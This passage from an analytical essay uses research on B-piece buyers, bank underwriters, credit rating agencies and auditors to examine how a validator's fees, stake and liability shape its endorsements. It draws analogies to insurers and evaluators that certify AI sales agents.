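Commercial mortgages, which are loans on property such as offices and shops, offer a closer parallel to a third-party validator. A specialist outsider, called the B-piece buyer, usually took the first-loss slice. *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation* (Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi, 2019) explains that this buyer could ask for weak loans to be removed from the pool and typically agreed its price before the safer slices were priced. Market participants generally assumed that it knew as much about the loans as the issuer did. Before the financial crisis, the sponsor (the firm that assembles the pool) essentially had no deal unless it could find a B-piece buyer, according to *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2018).

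These investors then unloaded the risk by selling their slices to collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which buy risky securities and issue new ones against them. A viewpoint article in Asset Securitization Report complained about B-piece buyers who, after 2005, collected fees and quickly passed on their first-loss position.

Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, found that when the informed parties kept less of the first-loss risk, the more senior slices were significantly more likely to default. The amount of that risk sold to affiliated CDOs within 12 months of the deal accounted for the entire effect. Other market participants could not see that the informed parties had reduced their stake, so they could not demand a better price for the extra risk.

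The investors may have sold the slices they already knew were bad, in which case selling did not cause any carelessness. To separate the two explanations, Ashcraft and colleagues used differences in first-loss investors' access to CDO funding, and the result held. This test works only if the investors with better access were not more careless for some unrelated reason. The evidence also comes from a single market in an unusual period, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its likely size in AI insurance. But a retailer relying on a validator's stake would have reason to worry under either explanation.

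After the crisis, American regulators required sponsors to retain at least 5 per cent of the risk and banned them from hedging it. A B-piece buyer can hold the stake instead, but must keep it for at least five years. Furfine compared commercial mortgages covered by the rule with exempt ones. The covered loans had loan-to-value ratios 3.6 percentage points lower and ran into trouble less often than their visible features would predict. Borrowers paid for the added safety through interest rates about 0.47 percentage points higher.

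Buyers can learn less from a compulsory stake even when it improves behaviour. Flynn and colleagues examined deals from 2017 and 2018 and found that issuers retained the legal minimum in every case they could check. Investors could therefore learn nothing from the size of the stake, though they could still learn from its form. An issuer can satisfy the rule with either the bottom slice, which in practice always went to an unaffiliated B-piece buyer, or 5 per cent of every slice. Securities from bottom-slice deals paid 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points less interest, when the average was about 1.3 points above the benchmark rate. The gap was much larger for the riskier investment-grade securities. Investors apparently found the bottom-slice deals more reassuring, but the B-piece buyer's inspection may not be the reason, because issuers chose the form themselves.

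The two forms respond differently to losses. The average deal was worth $730 million, so a 5 per cent stake of either form would be worth about $36.5 million. If the pool loses 4 per cent of its value, the holder of the bottom slice, which absorbs losses first, loses $29.2 million, while the holder of 5 per cent of everything loses less than $1.5 million. But if the loss grows from 10 to 20 per cent, the holder of the bottom slice loses nothing more, because that stake was wiped out at 5 per cent, while the other holder's loss doubles from $3.65 million to $7.3 million. By analogy, a first-loss stake suits an endorsement about routine data leaks, but an endorsement about catastrophes needs a stake that keeps losing money as the harm grows.

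Even a large stake may not reward being right. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025) studies a newer market in which sponsors keep about 18 per cent of each deal, in the riskiest slices. If the loans deteriorate enough to fail certain tests, cash that would have gone to the sponsor goes to the senior investors instead, so sponsors have a strong incentive to put off reappraising troubled properties. Sponsors that also controlled the companies managing the loans changed loan terms more often, bought more distressed loans out of the pool at full price, and reported fewer defaults.

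Senior investors benefit from a purchase at full price, so it doesn't simply cheat them. Broxterman and colleagues worry that the losses have moved to the sponsors' balance sheets, which may not be able to absorb them if conditions worsen. An AI validator could be in a similar position if it would have to pay for a leak and also decides whether an incident counts as one. A larger stake would then give it more to gain from deciding that no leak occurred.

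### Banks that sold their borrowers' bonds

Until the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, American commercial banks could lend money to a company and also underwrite its bonds, selling them to the public for a fee. A bank that privately knew a borrower was failing could sell the company's bonds and have the company repay its loan with the proceeds. The Act stopped banks from combining the two roles, partly because of this conflict of interest. If a financial interest in the issuer always corrupted an endorsement, the bonds that commercial banks underwrote should have done worse than those underwritten by investment banks, which generally did not lend.

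*Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994) found no sign of this. According to *Banks in Capital Markets* (Drucker and Puri, 2006), Kroszner and Rajan matched 121 bonds sold by commercial banks with investment-bank bonds of the same credit rating and similar date, size and maturity. By 1940, 32 per cent of the investment-bank bonds had defaulted, compared with 23 per cent of the commercial-bank bonds. By dollar volume, the gap was wider, at 28 against 11 per cent. The difference was strong among bonds below investment grade, where a bank's private knowledge would matter most, and insignificant among safer ones.

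Buyers seem to have understood this at the time. A 1996 study by Puri, which Drucker and Puri also describe, found that investors accepted lower yields on securities issued between January 1927 and September 1929 when a commercial bank underwrote them. The reduction in yield was largest for preferred stock, new issues and riskier borrowers, which are hard for outsiders to judge. It was close to zero for foreign government bonds, about which a bank had little private information.

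Investors had reasons to trust the banks. A bank learns about a company by lending to it, and it loses future business if it becomes known for selling bad bonds. But buyers also took the conflict of interest into account. Kroszner and Rajan (1995), in *Organization Structure and Credibility*, found that banks could certify bonds more credibly, and sell them at higher prices, if they kept underwriting more separate from lending. Some banks may have deserved suspicion. According to Drucker and Puri, the two banks that were the main targets of the Senate's investigation had sold securities that defaulted at significantly higher rates than those sold by other banks.

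These comparisons sort bonds by type of underwriter, without measuring how much each bank had lent to the issuer. A study of bonds from 1993 to early 1995 measured that lending. Low-rated companies paid less interest when their underwriter was also their lender, and bonds meant to repay bank debt showed no sign of a conflict. Regulators required barriers between lending and underwriting at the time, which may have helped prevent conflicts.

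The bank's incentives depend heavily on what the company does with the money it raises from the bondholders. If it builds a factory, the bank's loan is still outstanding, and the bank loses alongside the bondholders if the company fails. If it repays the loan, the bank's risk passes to the bondholders. Similarly, when a fund praises an AI developer, a retailer can ask whether a successful endorsement would help the fund sell its shares in the developer. If the fund has agreed to hold those shares for years and has inspected the agent, its opinion deserves more weight than its ownership alone would justify, but less than if endorsing had added to its possible losses.

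### Indemnities, commissions and reputations

In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims arising from its Copilot AI tools. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, call this a credible signal of quality and report that companies including OpenAI and Adobe were offering similar protection within months. (Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, a startup that sells AI insurance, and Trout was consulting for it.) Like a car maker's warranty, the promise gives Microsoft a financial stake in being right, and Microsoft is rich enough to keep it. But the promise comes from the seller, so it adds no independent judgment.

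It may also reveal more about the law than about the product. A company that expects courts to side with AI developers can offer the protection cheaply even if its model often reproduces other people's work. Once every large vendor offers similar protection, having it no longer distinguishes one vendor from another, much as investors learned nothing from a 5 per cent stake that everyone held. A buyer would have to compare the limits and exclusions. A startup's promise is worth no more than its assets, and Trout and colleagues report that some startups have bought insurance to make their commitments as credible as those of large vendors, so an outside insurer also has money at risk.

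The outsider that inspects does not always pay the losses. Suppose a managing general agent earns a $0.3 million commission for selecting and pricing the risk on the $1.5 million policy. If a covered leak occurs, it loses $1 million in profit commission and future business. When half of harms lead to payment, its threshold is 0.3 / (0.5 × 1), or 60 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the insurer, which has $50 million at risk. To match the insurer's threshold, the agent would need to have $10 million at risk.

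The insurer can narrow the gap by setting strict rules and checking the agent's decisions. If it leaves the choice to the agent, the retailer should rely on the agent's threshold, however large the policy limit. A profit commission also becomes a weaker incentive after heavy losses early in the year. Once one leak has wiped out the year's profit on the agent's policies, a second leak doesn't reduce the agent's commission any further unless the contract carries losses forward.

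A validator with only its reputation at stake can have a stricter threshold than the insurer. Suppose an evaluator charges $100,000 for an assessment and would lose $10 million in future profit if somebody traced a leak to an agent it had approved. If tracing succeeds half the time, its threshold is 0.1 / (0.5 × 10), or 2 per cent. Drucker and Puri describe a model by Puri in which banks' fear of losing future profits works this way, because investors update their opinion of a bank after seeing what it did last.

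But reputation is a poor bond for rare harms. To vouch that a catastrophe has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance, the same evaluator would need a reputation worth $2 billion. A new firm has little reputation to lose, and the owners of an old firm may be planning to sell it. A firm also backs all its endorsements with the same reputation, so if it has lost most of its clients over one failure, it has less reason to be careful with its next endorsement.

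An evaluator that discovers its own mistake also has a reason to keep quiet, since it loses clients only if they find out. A retailer could ask whether the evaluator has ever withdrawn a favourable report before anyone else found the problem, because withdrawing it would have lost the evaluator business that it might have kept by staying quiet.

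## Dependence on fees: the record of credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies are the best-documented example of a validator with little at stake except its reputation. Until about 1970, investors bought the agencies' ratings of bonds and other debt. But investors could easily pass a rating on, and Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that this free-riding cut the agencies' profits and weakened their incentives. Leland and Pyle later described the same problem in theory.

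The agencies therefore began to charge issuers, the companies and governments whose debt they rate. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. The issuer-pays model had advantages, because everyone could read the ratings for free and the agencies could assess information that issuers did not publish. But an issuer wants a high rating, not necessarily an accurate one, because a high rating lets it borrow at a lower interest rate.

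An agency's fee also came to depend on the rating it proposed. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) quotes a 2008 finding by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that an agency was typically paid only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes received a smaller fee for its analysis. A bank that disliked the proposed rating could take the deal to another agency.

Investors' lawsuits posed little threat to the agencies. The agencies successfully defended their ratings as opinions, which the US Constitution protects as free speech (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*). An investor had to prove that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and most cases ended before trial.

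The endorsement threshold shows why this combination is dangerous. Suppose an agency earns $500,000 for rating a deal. If the deal fails, there is a 50 per cent chance that investors will blame the agency, which would then lose $50 million in future profit. Its threshold is 0.5 / (0.5 × 50), or 2 per cent. Now suppose the bank behind the deal also brings the agency $10 million of future business, and will take it elsewhere if the agency refuses. The threshold rises to 10.5 / 25, or 42 per cent. A few banks had that kind of power in mortgage finance. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites an SEC sample in which 12 firms arranged 80 per cent of the deals backed by subprime loans, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit.

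### The mortgage ratings of 2006 and 2007

Banks pooled these loans and sold them in slices, and the safest slices usually got the top rating, AAA. The chairman of a Senate investigation said in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) that AAA investments had historically had an expected loss rate below 0.05 per cent. The three largest agencies increased their yearly revenue from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products like these.

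In July 2007 Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime mortgage securities within days of each other. On 30 January 2008 S&P downgraded more than 8,000 securities or put them on notice of a possible downgrade. According to Levin, by April 2010 the agencies had downgraded to junk 93 per cent of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91 per cent of those issued in 2007. These figures show that the agencies came to regard nearly all of their top grades in this market as badly wrong. They do not measure investors' losses, because a downgrade is a change of opinion.

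Internal documents suggest that commercial pressure influenced S&P's ratings. One S&P analyst complained that a new version of the ratings model was late because staff had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". In July 2006 S&P adopted a model that required 40 per cent more protection against losses for subprime securities rated BBB, the lowest investment grade, but did not use it to retest securities it had already rated. Efing and Hau quote a 2004 S&P memorandum that gave staff who managed client relationships a role in discussing rating criteria.

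Investigators looking for wrongdoing chose these documents, so we can't use them to judge how common it was. An SEC examination had covered more than two million emails, and only a few were embarrassing. Researchers had to study the ratings themselves to find out whether fees changed them.

### How a bad asset gets a good grade

An issuer can get an undeserved grade even if every agency is honest, by asking several agencies and publishing only the best result. Economists call this ratings shopping. Suppose each agency independently passes a bad asset 20 per cent of the time. An issuer that asks one agency has a 20 per cent chance of a pass. If it asks two, both catch the problem 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, so its chance of at least one pass is 36 per cent. With five agencies, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

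The same arithmetic applies to the AI sales agents in the earlier example, where ten in every hundred leak customer data. The last column of the table assumes that raters pass every sound agent, and that the maker of a leaky agent stops approaching raters once one of them passes it.

| Raters the seller is willing to try | Bad asset gets a pass, if each rater errs 5% of the time | Bad asset gets a pass, if each errs 20% of the time | Chance that an agent with a pass leaks, at 20% error |
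|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 7.0% |

A retailer that takes the pass at face value assumes the first row applies, when the last row may. Extra raters are a problem only if the seller can hide failures. If the seller has to publish the results from two raters and both are passes, the chance of a leak falls to about 0.4 per cent. These figures also assume that raters make independent mistakes. If they all use the same flawed test, they will reach the same result, so shopping around doesn't help the seller and a second pass gives the buyer no new information.

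Ratings shopping may explain why issuer-pays seemed to work for so long. In a 2009 model, Skreta and Veldkamp assume that every agency's forecast is unbiased and attribute the change to assets becoming more complex. Honest raters nearly agree about a simple asset, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them. Their forecasts for a complex asset vary more, and the most favorable one is likely to be much too high. The gap between the two error columns in the table has the same cause.

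In catering, unlike shopping, the agency itself shades its opinion to please the client. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, proposes a rating, and collects its fee only if the issuer decides to publish. It loses reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while others trust them. The agency inflates more when more investors are trusting, when defaults are rare, and when the client is large or likely to return. This makes ratings least reliable during booms. Under a broad range of assumptions, two competing agencies serve the market worse than one would, because the second gives issuers somewhere else to shop.

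Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that concern for its reputation keeps an agency from inflating ratings only if a large enough fraction of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. An agency that earns most of its money from ordinary corporate bonds would be foolish to risk that business for one mortgage deal. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it inflates ratings every time if its reputation is good enough. The revenue figures suggest that the large agencies were moving towards this condition from 2002 to 2007. A buyer who trusts an evaluator because of its long record should therefore check whether that record comes from the same line of business.

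Shopping and catering predict different things about securities with two ratings. If raters are honest and issuers shop, a security that passes with both raters should be safer than one that passes with only one, for the reason given above. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite for CDOs, which are securities built from slices of other securities. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid a premium for the second rating. Each agency also raised its ratings beyond its own model's result when the other's assumptions were more lenient. These findings are hard to explain by shopping alone and are roughly what catering would produce.

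### Tests of whether the payer matters

The switch to issuer-pays is an unusually clean test of whether fees influence ratings, because Moody's switched four years before S&P. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the economy or in bond quality should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it cannot easily explain the result.

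S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. This suggests a conflict of interest, although the ratings may instead have risen because working for issuers let S&P learn good news it would otherwise have missed. The average rise was small, at about a fifth of a rating category, and was worth roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year to the issuer in 1974.

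The distortions in structured finance were much larger. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one leading agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including its model's results before any adjustment. In a 2009 draft, they reported that 84 per cent of the adjustments increased the share of the deal rated AAA, and that the average adjustment raised it by 12.1 percentage points. In the fifth of deals with the worst model results, the AAA share was 42.6 per cent under the model and 69.4 per cent after the agency's adjustments. In the fifth with the best results, the agency made almost no adjustment.

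An adjustment can be good judgment if an analyst knows something that the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang checked obvious explanations, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, but these did not account for the pattern. Deals with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely later, the opposite of what well-informed judgment should produce. More than nine in ten AAA slices from before April 2007 met only the agency's own default standard for AA, one grade lower. In the draft, Griffin and Tang estimated that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA slices would have earned a BBB on average. The data come from one agency, however, and do not show why its staff made each adjustment.

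Efing and Hau looked more directly at the client relationship, comparing how much securitisation business each issuer gave each of the three big agencies with 1,404 ratings of whole deals from 1999 to 2011. They controlled for late payments on the underlying loans, cash reserves and other protections, and fixed differences between issuers. When an issuer's business with an agency was one standard deviation greater, the deal's ratings were better, implying an interest spread lower by 41 per cent of the sample average. The difference was larger for complex deals and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, as the theories of catering predict. Nearly all the deals were European, so the problem extended beyond American subprime loans. Part of the relationship could arise because issuers gave more work to agencies that already rated them favourably.

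Income from other services can have a similar effect. Since 2010, Indian regulators have required rating agencies to disclose whether they do other business with the companies they rate. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes work by Baghai and Becker, who compared different agencies' ratings of the same debt. They found that agencies that did other business with a company rated its debt 0.3 notches higher, a notch being the smallest step on the scale. An AI evaluator that also sells consulting or software to developers could have the same conflict, even if it charges nothing for the evaluation.

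Before the crisis, many policymakers wanted more competition among agencies because they expected investors to reward the most accurate. The growth of Fitch, a smaller agency, provided a test. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and the ratings were less closely related to bond prices. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

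Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch did best, which counts against the explanation that Fitch did best where defaults were hard to predict anyway. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Evidence on government debt is mixed as well. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share and fell after DBRS, a smaller competitor, gained share. The evidence that large clients get better ratings is stronger than the evidence that competition makes ratings worse.

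### Did liability fix it?

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made the agencies easier to sue. An investor now had to show only that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of a security, and the SEC gained new powers to punish inaccurate ratings. In the threshold model, the Act raised both the loss from a bad rating and the chance of having to pay it.

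Dimitrov and colleagues compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act, using data from 2006 to 2012. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the odds of a bond getting a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. Downgrades also became less informative to investors. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02 to 0.65 per cent, and the fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46 to 1.25 per cent. Upgrades moved bond prices as much as before.

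They attribute this to one-sided penalties. An investor may sue over a high rating if the company defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating if the company survives. An agency can therefore protect itself by lowering companies' ratings whatever its analysts think, and investors learn to ignore some of the downgrades. The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had little presence, and where Moody's and S&P presumably had more future profit to protect.

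Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because it counts any junk-rated bond that does not default within a year as a "false warning", and most correctly rated junk bonds survive that long. The Act also ended an exemption that had let companies share undisclosed information with rating agencies more freely than with others. *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that companies then shared less bad news with the agencies, and that downgrades became less timely. Downgrades may have become less informative both because the agencies were afraid and because they knew less. *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2022) found that the Act's effect depended on a bond's complexity, so an average over all bonds can hide improvements in some.

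Overcautious ratings may also have harmed the rated companies. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) report that after the Act, low-rated companies borrowed and invested significantly less than similar companies without ratings.

One provision went further and made agencies liable as experts if an issuer included their ratings in its official offering documents. The agencies refused to let issuers use the ratings there. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the requirement for those securities. The same thing happened in the earlier example of the $200 million policy limit, where the possible loss was so large that the insurer turned away even the good agents. Lawmakers who want AI evaluators to pay for their mistakes would have to consider that every evaluator might decline the work.

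Both agencies eventually paid settlements over their mortgage ratings, under older law. The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, and in February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government and a group of states. Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay about $864 million. S&P had rated about 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007 alone, so its settlement comes to less than $140,000 for each. The settlement also came more than seven years after the ratings, and a penalty on the firm that arrives so late does little to restrain staff who earn bonuses every year. A witness in the Senate investigation recalled questioning a banker about a deal and hearing the reply "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

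### The case for the agencies

The agencies' main defence is that they made the same honest mistake as nearly everyone else. Deven Sharma, then S&P's president, told Congress in 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening to the housing market. *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010) says that in early 2007 Moody's still believed its mortgage securities had enough protection against losses. The agencies had long records for traditional 30-year loans, of which 1 to 2 per cent defaulted, but little data on the newer and riskier kinds.

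Firms with their own money at stake made the mistake too. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, reported that Merrill Lynch's top managers were surprised to learn how many supposedly "super-safe" mortgage securities the bank held. Bond insurers used their own capital to guarantee similar securities. If the people who knew most about these securities chose to keep them, greater liability for the agencies might not have produced better ratings, because a validator that believes a false claim will endorse it however much it stands to lose.

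But many investors relied on the ratings instead of making their own judgment, so their losses are not independent evidence that the risk was impossible to see. A faulty model also cannot explain everything. Griffin and Tang's own simple simulation matched the agency's model fairly closely. The model may well have been too optimistic about housing, but the adjustments made the ratings more generous still. Shared error and dependence on fees probably both contributed, but nobody has convincingly measured how much each did.

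The agencies can also point to their record outside structured finance. Issuers paid for corporate ratings for decades without an obvious collapse in quality, and the bias that Jiang and colleagues found was small. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that defends issuer-pays, points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. But the agencies got the level of risk badly wrong. A retailer can use a ranking to choose between two AI agents, but it needs to know the level of risk to decide whether either is safe enough to handle customers' addresses.

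Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation does keep ratings sound, and they point to regulators' reliance on ratings. When the law lets a pension fund hold only investment-grade bonds, the fund may want the grade whether or not it is accurate. Dodd-Frank removed many such rules, and *The Game Changer* found that companies on the border between junk and investment grade then became less likely to buy a third rating. This suggests that some of them had been buying it to meet regulatory requirements rather than to get another opinion. If governments require AI developers to hold a certificate, developers could similarly want the certificate more than the inspection.

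### Changing who pays, and when

Dodd-Frank largely left the issuer-pays model in place. Congress told the SEC to study a system that would assign agencies to structured deals, but the SEC reported in 2012 without adopting one, and issuers in 2026 still normally choose and pay their raters. Mathis and colleagues had proposed a similar system called platform-pays, in which the issuer pays a central platform that picks the agency. The agency would then have no reason to please the issuer, although it might still want to please the platform.

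Making investors pay again would bring back free-riding and create other conflicts of interest, since an investor that already owns a bond wants its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that clients' positions bias investor-paid ratings, though less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated. However, Efing and Hau cite a comparison in which an agency paid by subscribers was quicker and more accurate than Moody's. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but denies that ending issuer-pays would be enough to make them accurate. Guaranteeing an agency's fee would remove its incentive to flatter anyone, but also its incentive to work hard.

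A less drastic change is to pay the agency before it reaches a conclusion. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three big agencies to agree to upfront fees for mortgage securities. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the incentive to inflate a rating, because the agency keeps the fee whatever rating it gives. The issuer can still discard a rating it dislikes and buy another, so Bolton and colleagues would also require issuers to disclose every rating they request. They add that somebody should oversee the agencies' methods, since a guaranteed fee may tempt agencies to skimp on the analysis.

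An AI developer could accept most of these terms voluntarily. It could pay an evaluator in advance, name every evaluator it hired in the past two years, and commit, before seeing the results, to publishing them. The retailer could then use the first row of the shopping table with more confidence. The evaluator would still hope for next year's contract, so the retailer should also ask how much of the evaluator's income comes from this developer.

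## Legal liability and the choice of auditor: the record of auditors

Companies choose and pay their auditors, much as bond issuers do with rating agencies, and an auditor also hopes to be rehired the next year. But investors have a better chance of suing an auditor than a rating agency. Professional standards set out the work an audit requires, so a court can ask whether the auditor did it. An auditor therefore risks paying damages as well as losing clients.

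That risk depends partly on who may sue. In the 1931 New York case *Ultramares*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make a careless auditor liable to everyone who might rely on its report. But in 1983, according to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that anyone who could foreseeably obtain and rely on an audit could sue over it. Wisconsin and California soon adopted even broader rules, though New Jersey and California later narrowed theirs.

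A claim can also cost an auditor far more than its share of the blame. The ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, gives the example of a fraud for which a court holds an employee 80 per cent responsible, a software company 10 per cent, and the auditor 10 per cent. If the employee has no money and the software company has closed, the auditor may have to pay all the damages.

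### Careful auditors and wealthy auditors

Liability can make an audit more valuable in two ways. It gives the auditor a reason to look harder, which makes the report more accurate, and it lets investors recover some of their losses if the report is wrong. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models the audit fee as paying for both the information in the report and a claim on the auditor's wealth, which investors can use only if the audit proves substandard.

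Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a company's accounts are badly wrong, in which case its shareholders would expect to recover $60 million from the auditor. Their potential claim is worth $3 million. If the auditor goes bankrupt, the company's shares should lose $3 million in value, even though its accounts are as accurate as before.

Liability may make auditors more careful, in which case audits should get worse when the law protects auditors' assets. Investors may also value the auditor's wealth as insurance, in which case clients' share prices should fall when the auditor can no longer pay damages, especially at companies that are likely to fail. Only the effect on care helps a retailer judge whether an AI sales agent will leak customer data. Suing the agent's auditor might compensate the retailer for a leak, but the right to sue makes the auditor's report more accurate only if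 it makes the auditor work harder.

Lawsuits bankrupted Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest American audit firm, in 1990. Menon and Williams reported in 1994 that the share prices of the firm's clients fell when the news came out, as the insurance theory predicts. However, the prices may also have fallen because the clients had to find a new auditor, or because investors wondered whether a firm with so many lawsuits had done its audits properly.

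Evidence from other audit firms is mixed. Pacini and Hillison, in *Client-firm market reaction to regulatory action against a major accounting firm*, found only limited evidence that the share prices of Ernst & Young's clients fell after news that California might revoke the firm's licence over a savings bank fraud. A study of KPMG is a cleaner test, because prosecutors were investigating its tax services and not its audits. Its clients' shares fell when criminal charges looked more likely and rose on reports of a settlement. The changes came mainly from clients in financial distress or likely to face lawsuits, whose investors had the most use for a solvent auditor.

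### What happened when auditors had less to lose

Britain reduced auditors' exposure from 2001 by letting audit firms become limited liability partnerships. Open claims against its six largest audit firms had risen from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993, and auditors had lobbied for protection. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, illustrate the change with a partnership that has $50 million in the firm and loses a $150 million lawsuit. Under the old rules, the partners could lose the $50 million and up to $100 million of their personal wealth. In a limited liability partnership, they still lose the $50 million, but only the negligent partner can also lose personal assets.

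This could make audits worse or better. Partners have less reason to check one another's work, because a colleague's mistake no longer threatens their savings. But each partner has more reason to do their own audits well, since they can now protect their savings by avoiding negligence.

Lennox and Li compared 38 audit firms that switched to limited liability with 57 that kept unlimited liability, using nearly 393,000 audits from 1999 to 2008. They measured how often auditors flagged problems in their opinions and, in two ways, how far clients relied on unusual or unreliable accounting adjustments. None of these measures changed significantly after firms switched. Neither did audit fees or market shares, so clients apparently saw no loss of quality.

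The switching firms did take on relatively more publicly traded companies, whose auditors face a greater risk of lawsuits. When an auditor has less to lose, its endorsement threshold rises, so it can accept clients it would once have turned away while being as careful as before with each one.

After the British reform, firms could still lose their capital and negligent partners could still lose their homes, so the reform can't show how auditors would behave with nothing at risk. Lennox and Li discuss a study of Chinese audits from 2000 to 2004, which found that unlimited partnerships were more likely than limited liability corporations to flag problems. A corporation protects even the negligent partner, which may explain the difference. China's weaker legal institutions may also have made liability more important there.

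American auditors' exposure fell too, mostly in court. In *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020) found that between 1996 and 2016 shareholders filed fewer federal suits against auditors, judges dismissed more of them, and settlements eventually shrank. Better audits do not seem to explain all of this, because even when a company corrected its profits downwards by at least 10 per cent, shareholders became less likely to sue its auditor, particularly after 2011.

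That year the Supreme Court decided *Janus*, which made it harder to sue anyone other than the party with final authority over a false statement. Lower courts had earlier applied different rules in different regions, so Honigsberg and colleagues could compare regions where the law changed with regions where it did not. They found strong evidence that *Janus* reduced what auditors had to pay. In the threshold model, the decision lowered q, the chance that a validator has to pay when its endorsement is wrong. Auditors still faced regulators and claims under state law, so their total exposure may have fallen by less.

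It is less clear whether American audits got worse after Congress restricted investor lawsuits in 1995. A study published in 2003 found that clients of the largest audit firms made more unusual accounting adjustments after the restriction. But Lennox and Li point out that such studies had no comparison group of unaffected firms, and that all the major American audit firms became limited liability partnerships at about the same time.

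An auditor can also reduce its exposure without any change in the courts. In the model in *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995), the wealthiest auditors incorporate when they gain the right to, then take wealth out of the company. A retailer that judges an auditor's exposure by its brand or its owners' wealth may therefore overestimate how much the auditor could lose.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

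Arthur Andersen had as much to lose as almost any validator. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 staff and yearly revenue of about $9 billion. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron had hidden debts and losses in partnerships that it left off its balance sheet, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and prosecutors indicted the firm on 14 March 2002. Mises Daily describes the indictment as old news to the stock market by that date. Many clients left, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies in August 2002. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

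Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue. Suppose that the firm was worth $5 billion to its partners, and that a failed audit had a 50 per cent chance of destroying it. If signing brought in only one year's fees of $52 million, the expected loss would exceed the fees once the chance of a failed audit passed 52 / (0.5 × 5,000), or about 2 per cent. If Enron's future business was worth another $250 million, that threshold would rise to about 12 per cent. On these figures, the firm as a whole should have refused to sign if it thought there was a one-in-five chance that the accounts would bring Enron down.

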